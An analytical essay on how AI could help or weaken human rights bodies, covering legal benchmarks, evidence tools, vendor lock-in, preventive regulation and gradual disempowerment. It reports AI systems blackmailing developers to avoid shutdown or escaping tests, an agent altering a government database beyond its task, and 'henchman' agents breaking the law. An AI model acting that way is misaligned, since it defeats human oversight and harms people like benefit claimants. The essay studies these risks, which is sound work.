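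Google's Gemini 3 scored 58% overall, OpenAI's GPT-5 54% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 51%. The three models picked the right treaty article 72% to 77% of the time but did worse at identifying the failure, scoring 47% to 54% on one version of the question and 60% to 71% on another. A model that can pick the right article but misses violations would sort complaints poorly.

The pilot is too small to settle much. It covers one right, and three of its nine scenarios received no expert ratings. When two people judged whether 40 sets of proposed remedies were good enough, they agreed barely more often than chance, so some of the models' "errors" may be points on which lawyers disagree. Thais and colleagues also object to anyone using the test to assess human professionals, so it cannot show whether a committee's own staff would do better or worse than 58%.

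The second test concerns advice to individuals. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages from fictional people asking for help, based on conditions that the UN and other bodies had documented in more than 80 regions. The senders never state the main obstacle in their lives. A student in the United States might say that she cannot get to her father's burial, but not mention the travel ban that stops her. To check that the clues were fair, the team showed 200 of the messages to people who knew the regions, who recognised the situation in 94.5% of cases.

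Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and on a sample its scores agreed well with those of people from the regions. All 15 models scored lower for giving advice the person could act on than for understanding the situation, by 24% on average. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had nearly closed this gap, with 4.17 for usable advice and 4.41 for understanding. It averaged only 3.08 for safety, though this was the highest safety score of any model.

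Many of the dangerous answers assumed that the authorities would help. Models recommended that a North Korean teenager who asked about a suspicious device tell the local authorities, and suggested that a woman under pressure to marry her rapist call the police. A human rights body that uses a model could make a similar mistake when it checks whether someone has tried every remedy in their own country. People can skip remedies that would clearly be useless, but a model that assumes the police will help may mark their complaints as premature. *HearsayBench* did not test this, and a court or committee should do so before it uses a model to help with that decision.

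### Satellite images, leaked documents and witnesses

Investigators of mass abuses often have more evidence than they can examine. They could train a model on pairs of satellite images taken before and after known attacks, then run it over a whole region. The model would mark places where roofs had vanished or the ground looked freshly dug. An analyst would examine each one and look for witnesses, since a picture of a burnt village doesn't show who burnt it. Amnesty International tried a version of this for Darfur. Thousands of online volunteers marked damaged villages on satellite images, and researchers used their answers to train a model.

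Software would turn scans of leaked documents into searchable text, translate them and link names, dates and payments across the files. The investigator would then open the original pages behind each link. Some judges told Satterthwaite that they already use AI to search and summarise very large bodies of evidence. Ziegler (2026), in *The impact of AI on human rights*, republished a Swiss government statement that AI could make a major difference to transitional justice, the work of dealing with a country's past abuses. Much of that work involves old archives.

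But exposing the same files could get someone killed. A leaked police archive may name informants, and a witness statement can identify its author even with the name removed, for example if it describes a night when only one nurse was on duty. An investigator who uploads such a file to a commercial AI service has to trust the company, its staff, its security and the government that can order the company to hand over data. Laurent Pettiti, a Paris lawyer, told the Council of Europe meeting that lawyers must control sensitive data at every stage, including when outside providers handle it. He also asked for strict limits on transfers and a ban on reusing the data.

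Institutions can run a model on their own computers, but smaller models are less capable. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, which fits on a single high-end chip, scored only 34% on the human rights benchmark. Larger open models do better. In *HearsayBench*, Kimi-K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, beat several commercial models and roughly matched the best on safety, though a rights organisation would need much more hardware to run it. For a file that could expose a witness, the extra errors may be worth accepting, because an investigator can correct a bad translation but not undo a leak.

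### Drafting and the problem of checking

The European Court plans a chatbot that would answer legal questions from the Court's case law. Anyone drafting with such a tool would have to watch for invented cases. Satterthwaite cites a study in which specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study came out in June 2025, so current tools may well be better. Fikfak expects more trouble in areas such as slavery and forced labour, where the Court has decided few cases. She also worries that a chatbot may state the outcome of a case without the facts that explain it.

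Satterthwaite calls the usual answer, that a person will check the draft, "the myth of verification". A judge often cannot tell whether flawed data influenced a model's answer, and repeating all of the tool's work to check it saves no time.

Her objection is much stronger for some tasks than for others. An analyst can look at a marked satellite image in a minute, and a lawyer can open a cited judgment almost as quickly. But a judge has to read the whole file to find out what a summary left out. AI therefore helps most where evidence is slow to find but quick to check. Institutions should be more careful with summaries and drafts, even though these look like routine office work.

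Experiments could show how much checking people really do. Satterthwaite describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that compares judges who have an AI tool called JudgeGPT with judges who do not. Fikfak wants the European Court to run its own tests before it introduces a chatbot, and to study whether the chatbot changes which applicants succeed as well as how fast the lawyers work.

### The tools treaty bodies still lack

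The UN's human rights committees are a long way from having AI of their own. They have had an online complaint form only since December 2023, according to ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by rights organisations. The UN rights office has begun building a case-management system for complaints but has no dedicated money for it. In 2023 the committees' chairs asked for a shared platform for documents from states. The organisations were still asking for it in February 2026, along with simple translation tools for drafts.

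UN agencies are using AI to screen Ethiopian gold miners for tuberculosis and to detect methane leaks faster, according to allAfrica's *AI for Good* (2026). A complaint to the committees takes an average of 6.8 hours of work before staff register it, ISHR and its partners report, and the UN's funding formula excludes this stage. Even modest software that identified missing documents and translated the rest could save some of those hours without making any decisions.

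Money is the main obstacle. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reports that states agreed to cut 18 of the posts that support the committees, 16% of the 2025 total, and that the funding crisis was still unresolved in November. Governments may treat AI as a reason to cut more. Abdellaoui's *Artificial Intelligence at UN* (2026) says the UN promised its staff that AI would make them more efficient rather than replace them, but that in the language services this has meant leaving posts unfilled. If the committees lost staff in the same way, they would have fewer people to check the software's output.

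### Buying tools from the companies under investigation

The best models belong to a few companies, and a human rights body may need to investigate one of those companies. Satterthwaite warns that courts could become locked in to a single supplier and have to keep paying a licence fee or risk losing access to their own data. Suppliers can also use trade secrecy to keep judges from learning how a tool works. Her report describes American criminal cases in which the developer of ShotSpotter, an AI system that detects gunfire, withheld its source code on these grounds. An investigator who relied on a tool whose workings were secret would struggle to defend the findings in court.

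A supplier can also come under pressure from its own government. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, whom the United States had sanctioned. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the Court. Whatever happened, an institution that investigates powerful states should plan for losing its software during a case.

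An institution could reduce the risk by using models from rival companies and having people examine the cases where they disagree. *HearsayBench* did something similar, using a Google model to score the answers and an OpenAI model to check part of the scoring. The two agreed closely, which makes favouritism by either model less likely, but models that learned from much the same text could make the same mistakes. Running an open model on its own computers would protect the institution from being cut off, though the model would be somewhat less capable. Satterthwaite proposes a global fund for AI, with part of the money reserved for legal uses, which could help poorer countries pay for alternatives.

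Independence is hardest when the system under investigation is among the most capable in the world. The institution can then use a model from the system's developer, a rival's model that may be no better, or an open model that is probably weaker. The open model will help only as far as weaker models can supervise stronger ones, which researchers have begun to test. For the next few years, investigators will probably have to buy AI from the companies they oversee and write contracts that guarantee continued access, the right to inspect and sole control of their own data.

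### Whether people are owed a human judge

Satterthwaite would object to letting the tools decide cases even if they were accurate, private and independent of the companies. She reads the right to a fair tribunal as a right to a human judge, and the right to choose one's own lawyer as a right to a human lawyer. The judges she consulted agreed that a person, never AI, must make final decisions. Some pointed to the sensitivity that family cases need, and others said that only a human verdict respects the dignity of someone accused of a crime.

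Her reading of the law is influential but not binding. The treaties promise an independent and impartial tribunal but do not explicitly require its members to be human, presumably because nobody drafting them imagined anything else. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, a Polish journal article whose title means "the right to be judged by a human", argues that both the European Convention and the UN covenant on civil and political rights imply such a right, and calls for making it explicit.

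Some of the judges also told Satterthwaite that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions. This argument is less convincing now that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The case for a human judge is stronger if it holds however capable AI becomes. Pakistan's Supreme Court made such a case in 2025 on grounds of legitimacy, when it wrote that people need to believe "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

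Supporters of AI-assisted oversight can accept all of this. The right concerns who decides a case, so institutions could automate much of the investigation and leave the decision to people. An ombudsman who tests a benefits system with invented claimants is not judging anybody, and neither is an analyst looking for burnt villages.

Satterthwaite doubts that they can keep the two apart. A judge may ignore evidence that a summary plays down, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its meaning. People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestions, which researchers call automation bias. Fikfak and Helfer add that people sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a correct suggestion. They report that training and warnings have done little to reduce either tendency.

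A model trained on past judgments will tend to repeat them, which is a longer-term risk for human rights law in particular. The European Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and has extended it to problems its drafters never considered, such as climate change. If such a model had sorted the Court's applications before the Swiss climate case, it might well have classed that case as hopeless. Lena's complaint about an AI agent would be just as unfamiliar to the model.

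Fikfak and Helfer want courts to tell the parties which tool they used in a case and whether the judges accepted, changed or rejected its recommendation. This would at least give Lena something to object to. Some scholars go further and propose a right to opt out of automation. Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting that such a right would force courts to run separate tracks and use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

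Lena might prefer a machine's answer this month to a person's in six years, if she could appeal to a person afterwards. A benefits tribunal could offer her that appeal, but the European Court could not, because it is the last court she can turn to.

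## The view that rights must be protected before AI is deployed

An appeal can help Lena only if the harm can be reversed. The agency can repay her benefits, but it could not recall her medical file if its software leaked it, and no court can undo a death. Some lawyers and UN officials therefore conclude that, with very capable AI, most legal protection has to come before the system is deployed.

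### Harm that complaints miss

Lena's case could take six years. In that time, a system that decides two million payments a month would make 144 million decisions. Its supplier updates it monthly, so by the time the committee ruled, the version that stopped her payments would be about seventy updates old and no longer in use.

Small harms escape oversight in a different way. If the system underpaid every claimant by four euros a month, the agency would keep €96 million a year that it owed them. Each claimant would lose €48 a year, which is less than most lawyers charge for an hour, and few would notice.

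Sometimes nobody can tell who the victims are. Suppose 100,000 disabled people apply for a training scheme. A fair system would accept 30,000 of them, but the agency's system accepts only 27,000, all of whom the fair system would also have accepted. The other 3,000 are wrongly rejected, along with 70,000 people whom a fair system would also have rejected. Each of the 73,000 rejected applicants therefore has about a 4% chance of being a victim. Unless somebody can rerun the applications through a corrected system, a judge who asks whether the software probably harmed a particular applicant has to answer no for all 73,000, including the 3,000 it did harm.

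The law professor Yuval Shany discusses this kind of harm in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He calls the victim-centred enforcement that many human rights bodies practise "largely ineffective" against AI, because so much of the damage is dispersed and hidden. He also says that a victim may struggle to find anyone to hold responsible when several companies have contributed to a system that behaves unpredictably.

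Lawyers who prefer to act after harm occurs can fairly reply that the prospect of paying damages makes people careful in advance. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, doubt that this will be enough. Victims may not detect what an AI agent did or be able to prove that it caused their loss, and a company may not have enough assets to pay what it owes. In the United States, their main concern, legal immunities also protect the government and its officials from many lawsuits. Liability insurance could help if insurers rewarded safer customers, but O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that cyber insurance does not seem to have made companies much more secure.

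### Shany's seven rights

Shany wants an "international AI bill of human rights". Some of its seven rights spell out what existing rights mean for AI, while others, such as the right to a human decision, would be largely new.

| Right | What it would add | A limit Shany accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Safe, reliable and affordable systems | Cost, and the need to withhold risky systems |
| Privacy | Protection at every stage from data collection to output, and a ban on the most intrusive surveillance | Restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate |
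| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Tests for unequal results, including for groups that discrimination law has not traditionally covered | Distinctions with an objective and reasonable basis |
| Transparency and explanation | Notice that an algorithm is in use, and its real reasons in plain language | Trade secrets, and what is technically possible |
| Freedom from algorithmic manipulation | Protection from systems that deceive people or exploit their weaknesses | Trivial advertising, and nudges to smoke less |
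| A human decision and human contact | A person to decide, or to hear an appeal, in matters such as welfare and immigration | Routine matters such as parking tickets |
| Accountability | Testing before launch, continuing review and a remedy for harm | Legal shields for companies that follow the industry's best standards |

The right to accountability would make the biggest difference to Lena. Human rights law already promises victims a remedy. Shany would add duties to assess risks, test systems before launch and keep reviewing them. He writes that these measures need not depend on any one person's claim. A regulator could then fault the agency for launching an untested system, even if the system had not yet stopped any payments.

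The right of access, by contrast, favors earlier deployment. Shany thinks that failing to use AI can also harm people's rights, and someone whose cancer a new system would have caught has a legitimate grievance if regulators held it back for two years. He limits the right to systems cleared for use, so it does not let anyone bypass the tests, but it would give regulators a reason to hurry.

For now, Shany would issue the seven rights as soft law, meaning a text that guides states and companies without legally binding them. He held four consultations with experts, most of whom thought a global treaty was unlikely and expected any such treaty to be very weak. Participants who had helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention said its drafters considered including a detailed list of rights but dropped the idea because they saw no political prospect of agreement. Shany also favors soft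 law on principle, because he thinks representative bodies should write the binding rules, rather than judges or experts like himself.

Shany's model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948 as a non-binding statement. It became the basis for two binding covenants in 1966. The precedent is encouraging, but the covenants came eighteen years after the declaration, and Shany himself writes that there is "little time to waste".

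### Türk's call for red lines

Ten months after the white paper, Volker Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, asked for something stricter. In *HRC 63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on September 7, Türk (2026) sided with people in the industry who fear that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. He said a system is "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test or blackmails its developers to stop them switching it off.

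Türk wanted "cast iron guarantees" on AI safety and security before it is too late. He said that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and for AI companies to work together much more closely on security. He said he would write to the companies within days.

A red line is a limit set in advance rather than weighed case by case. Human rights law has few of these, the best known being the ban on torture. Most rights, including Shany's seven, leave some room to argue that a restriction was justified. A red line leaves none, which makes sense if a single mistake could be irreversible. In June, Türk's office had asked states not to use AI in sensitive areas if they cannot effectively reduce its risks. A shared red line would also bind governments that were satisfied with their own safeguards.

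But Türk did not say exactly where the lines should be or who should do the verifying, and he cannot order any state or company to accept them. In the same speech, he warned that chronic underfunding was endangering the treaty bodies.

### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI that might wipe out humanity, so the obligation does not depend on a new agreement.

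The argument begins with the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law, but treaties and courts have since applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. Druzin and his co-authors conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They think it fits AI well because experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

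The three lawyers connect the principle to the right to life, partly because human rights law already has courts and committees that could hear a case. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee said in a general comment that a state can violate this right by failing to act on a reasonably foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. Shany, who led the drafting of that comment, compared intervening at the last minute to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". The European Court of Human Rights held in *Budayeva v. Russia*, a case about mudslides, that the state's duty to protect life extends to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a person. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 opinion that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad that originates on its territory.

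Together, these rulings would oblige a country with a leading AI company to regulate it for the benefit of people everywhere. The European Court has said that rules for dangerous activities must cover their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". Druzin and colleagues would also put the burden of proof on developers, who have most of the information. A developer would have to understand what harm its system could do before authorities allowed the system onto the market.

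The first step in this argument is the weakest. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and scholars still disagree about how far it applies outside environmental matters. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in its general comment, but in a passage about environmental damage and climate change. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, it found no breach of the right to life when the threat from rising seas was ten to fifteen years away.

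On a more modest reading, precaution allows states to regulate without proof of danger but does not require them to. A government that wanted to restrict risky AI could still cite the principle in its defense if another country complained under trade law. On either reading, human rights law does not bind the companies directly, and the article leaves open what form the regulation should take.

Some critics, such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, would rather wait. He argues that regulating now would delay assured benefits to guard against an uncertain danger, and that regulators will know more later. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators could use what they learned from plane crashes to make later planes safer, but Druzin and colleagues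 warn that with AI there may be only one chance to get this right.

### Bans, approval, audits and incident reports

The simplest preventive tool is a ban on a particular use, because an official can often see what someone is doing with a system without knowing how it works. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to cause them significant harm. But as Shany points out, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where the harm could be worst. Türk also wants to ban weapons that can kill without human involvement. He cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August.

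Banning a kind of behaviour is harder, because only experiments can show whether a model would, for example, try to escape from a test.

Under an approval system, Lena's benefits agency would have had to show a regulator that its software rarely stopped payments by mistake before using it. This would have protected the right to social security of everyone the agency served, including people who would never have complained. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors support approval for AI agents that do high-stakes government work. They are unsure about requiring it of private companies, because it could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty, and because strict limits on who may have powerful AI could create new dangers.

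Outside audits are well suited to protecting equality. An auditor with the results for every applicant to the training scheme could compare disabled applicants with similar non-disabled ones and find the three-point gap that no single applicant could prove. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, wants independent audits to be binding on the companies behind high-risk systems. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also asks that companies be required to disclose risks before deployment, and for agreement on when to pause or prohibit an AI system.

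Incident reports come too late to prevent the first harm, but they can help prevent it from being repeated. If another country's benefits agency had reported that its software was confusing people with the same name, Lena's agency could have checked for the problem before March. Reports also help existing victims, since someone who learns that a system has gone wrong can ask whether it went wrong in their case.

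### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

The most ambitious idea is to build the protection into the AI itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. If the agent that altered Lena's record while working on something else had been built this way, it would have looked for another way to do its task, because breaking into a government database is a crime.

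The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. They warn that there may be a market for henchmen without legal intervention.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions, so developers could instead design an agent to find the relevant law, reason about it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The law would impose duties on the agent without giving it rights. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, the idea builds on agency law, under which people who act for others must still obey the law.

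The case for such agents is strongest inside government. A minister who wants to cut off political opponents' benefits needs many officials to cooperate, and some will refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent that just does what its user wants has neither reason to refuse, so a government that replaced its officials with agents like that could lose an important check on its behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents before they take on government roles, and allow only those that reach a minimum score.

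More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 and found several problems. People tolerate some laws only because the authorities rarely enforce them, and an agent that strictly obeyed every rule could make those laws oppressive. Someone also has to decide whether agents should follow a law's wording or its purpose. And an agent might learn that men commit more violent crime than women, then refuse a man's request that it would have granted if a woman had made it.

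Human rights lawyers have another reason to be careful about law-following agents, which might report critics of the president in a country that bans such criticism. O'Keefe and colleagues base much of their case on the legitimacy of laws that democracies make, so their case is weaker for dictatorships. Developers could train agents to put human rights treaties above national law, but the governments that most often violate those treaties would be the least likely to buy such agents.

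### What exists at the end of 2026

The new American state laws mainly require developers to disclose information rather than get permission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

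In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though these start only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such laws target the companies that build the most advanced models, so they would do little about a benefits agency that uses an ordinary matching system badly.

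International commitments are weaker still. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

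Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also called for credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the makers of aircraft and medicines had earned trust because they were held to account, and that AI companies should meet the same standard, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

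Guterres has little faith in voluntary restraint. In September he said that isolated pauses nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that President Trump and top executives agreed that same month on a plan that relies mainly on self-regulation. Any global framework would be much weaker without the United States, where many leading companies are based.

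### The risks of acting early

Most of these tools require someone who can tell whether a system is safe. IHRB admits that the field lacks widely accepted independent methods for checking whether AI meets safety and rights standards. Without such methods, a regulator has to approve systems on trust or refuse them all. Supporters of precaution would accept the refusals, at least for the most dangerous uses, but people would then go without systems that might have helped them.

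Rules written early can also miss risks that emerge later. None of Shany's seven rights specifically addresses AI escaping its developers' control, which alarmed Türk only ten months later. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the related problem that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around safeguards against market manipulation that regulators designed for human traders.

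This is a good reason to prefer broad duties to test and report over long lists of forbidden techniques, but it does little to justify waiting. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it "reckless" to wait patiently for a solution and equally naive to expect the legal order to adapt by itself. Regulators could at least learn from incident reports what their rules had missed.

Human rights lawyers worry that if everything becomes a right, governments may take each one less seriously, a problem known as "rights inflation". Admitting that the law has gaps may also be risky. If Lena sued next year for an explanation of the agency's decision, its lawyers could cite Shany's proposed right to explanation as evidence that no general right exists yet. Shany answers that his list would complement existing rights, not replace them. He also thinks that judges who stretch old rights can provoke a political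 backlash and turn privacy into a "mega-right" with no clear limits. He is probably right about that in the long run, but it would not help Lena much in court next year.

### What rights bodies would do

Under a preventive system, engineers would do most of the testing, but they could not settle what counts as passing. An engineer might find that the software wrongly stops half a percent of payments. It is a question about rights whether that is acceptable when some people have nothing else to live on. National human rights institutions could ask disabled claimants that question before the launch, while the agency can still change the design.

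Courts could ask whether the government had any system for approving AI, much as the European Court of Human Rights examined Switzerland's climate rules. They would not have to understand the software to notice that nobody independent had tested it. Treaty bodies could raise the same point when they review a state's report, which they can do without a complaint from a victim. People would still need these institutions when a system passed its tests but harmed someone.

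Special rapporteurs could start asking governments about AI systems now, because they can write before anyone has been harmed. In February, a month before Lena's payments stopped, a rapporteur could have written to her government to ask who had tested the system and what they had found.

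## The view that human institutions will lose their hold on AI

That letter would help Lena only if someone in her government cared about being asked. Human rights bodies have little power to compel governments, so they depend on ministers who want votes, officials who want to avoid trouble and a public that can protest. Some AI researchers think that very capable AI will give governments less reason to care about any of these people. If they are right, more money, AI tools and early rules will all help less than hoped, because a government has to pay for each of them and then accept the results.

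### Why governments let anyone check them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why governments treat people tolerably well. Elections are one reason, and a less visible one is that states cannot run without people. Workers produce what the government taxes, soldiers and police keep it in power, and officials carry out its decisions. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

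AI could take over most of this work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people checking every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments worry about falling behind their rivals. Each replacement may be sensible, and the authors accept that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

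But a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies loses much less when its citizens are ill, uneducated or angry. If it also has AI that can predict and stop protests, it has even less to fear from their anger. Elections could continue and every law could stay the same, while ministers had less and less reason to give way to citizens' demands.

People would also struggle to use one kind of power to win back another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for money on a state that used to depend on them. Kulveit and his co-authors call this whole process gradual disempowerment. It does not require any AI system to rebel. They think it could become permanent and might end in human extinction. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

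If Lena's payments stopped in a country like this, a court could still order the agency to repay her. Today, an official who ignored the order would risk punishment, and police or bailiffs would help enforce it. If software ran the agency and the government controlled the machines that enforced court orders, the judge could threaten hardly anyone with punishment except the minister in charge of those machines.

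The ombudsman would probably lose influence sooner, because ministers listen to it mainly to avoid the embarrassment of ignoring it. That embarrassment matters a lot when the government needs the public's work, taxes and goodwill as well as its votes. It would matter much less if the government needed only votes and had AI helping to win them.

A treaty body might not notice the change. The government could have AI write a complete report, submit it on time and answer every question the committee asked, which is more than many states do today. It could then ignore the recommendations, because the journalists and campaigners pressing for them at home would have little power over it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards could survive this way without controlling the AI that carries out policy, and that people might need more AI to review its decisions.

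### Officials who refuse, leak or testify

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking unchecked power, but very capable AI could also help a leader who wants it. Drawing on his time as a lawyer at the US Justice Department, Rozenshtein (2025) says in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that federal employees have a lot of freedom in practice, because no president can supervise millions of them. AI could apply the president's preferences to each of their decisions. It could also replace many of them. He reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000.

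People who carry out orders have reasons to resist unlawful ones. They have consciences, the law protects them from dismissal for refusing, and a later government might prosecute them for obeying. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that AI would have none of these reasons by default, because its makers would train it to obey. It would not leak secrets either. O'Keefe and his colleagues list scandals that came out only because insiders spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They expect officials who understand this may give their most controversial work to AI.

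Human rights courts rely on such insiders too. In the Velásquez case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights heard from Florencio Caballero, who said he had belonged to Battalion 316, the army unit responsible for the kidnappings. He described how the unit watched its targets and seized them in unmarked pickup trucks, confirmed that it had secret jails, and said that its files held a list of people who had disappeared. Caballero had not taken part in kidnapping Velásquez, but he testified that a lieutenant had told him that the kidnappers tortured Velásquez and then handed him over to executioners who killed him.

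Honduras objected that Caballero had deserted and broken his military oath. The judges unanimously rejected the objection, though they reserved the right to weigh his evidence. The head of Honduran intelligence told them that Caballero had only been a driver.

Other insiders had talked as well. Velásquez's sister testified that a former head of military intelligence had held a press conference in Mexico City and blamed a special squad. A former prisoner said that a sergeant he had met in a bar told him who had taken Velásquez away. Software would not provide insider accounts like these.

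The case also shows that human officials can be a weak protection. If Caballero's account is right, enough soldiers obeyed for more than a hundred people to disappear. Refusal protects people only when many officials refuse, but a single deserter can tell a court where to look. If AI replaces such officials, investigators may therefore lose more from having fewer witnesses than from having fewer people who refuse orders.

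Companies could become harder to investigate for the same reason, since a company whose AI agents do most of its engineering has fewer employees who might warn a regulator. In November, Türk complained that a handful of technology firms were ruling AI in a medieval way, according to Euronews' *UN-Menschenrechtschef Türk* (2026).

AI developers could restore some of the resistance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its general-access models, tells Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help with one, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Unlike law-following AI, Claude is supposed to refuse even where the law has failed to prevent the abuse.

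The document is much more cautious about whistleblowing. If Claude finds evidence that the business it works for is committing a huge fraud, Anthropic generally wants it to raise concerns or stop work rather than take more drastic action on its own. There are good reasons for this, since Claude may not know the whole story and someone may be trying to trick it into making a false accusation. But an AI trained this way, though it might refuse to join Battalion 316, probably wouldn't testify against it, which would leave investigators without an insider.

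### Whether people have rights because they are needed

The best real-world evidence for gradual disempowerment comes from "rentier states", whose governments live off oil or similar income. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. They hardly need taxes from everyone else, so they have less reason to listen to them.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, makes the same comparison. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have few political rights. Both countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which people may live well but lose influence.

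Norway is harder for the theory to explain. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's sudden wealth. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their example does not show what would happen if the state no longer needed them to.

Being needed is not enough to give people rights. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved and gave them none. People can also have rights without being useful to the state. Lena lives on a disability benefit, pays little tax and will never be a soldier, yet the law entitles her to an income and lets her sue the government for it. Law and moral belief must be part of the reason people have rights.

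A supporter of the theory could reply that Lena's political strength comes from other people, whom the state does need. Her neighbours work and pay taxes, and many of them support disability benefits because they may need them someday. If AI made nearly everyone as dispensable to the state as Lena, she would lose that source of strength. No country has ever been in that position, so we cannot settle the argument by looking at history.

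Kulveit and his co-authors concede that it is hard to measure how well a society serves its people, since there is nothing outside the society to compare it with. They suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes. According to figures they cite, labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, so the pressure they expect to weaken was still largely in place when they wrote.

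### What the critics say

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that those who own the companies and machines would still receive the income from AI. Governments could also tax any AI that earned money for itself. The notes question why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI could warn them. Their author guesses that, if AI does what its developers intend, extreme concentration of power in a few people is about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans.

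This is a good objection to the forecast, but it should not reassure a human rights lawyer. According to the same notes, states would still have less incentive to look after their citizens, and much of the purpose of human rights law is to protect people from a powerful few. Lena would be no better off if a human, rather than an AI, ignored her court order.

The notes' view of timing is more hopeful, because a gradual problem gives people a chance to study it and respond as it develops, perhaps with AI's help. But according to the theory, people's power to respond shrinks as the problem grows, which makes this argument less convincing.

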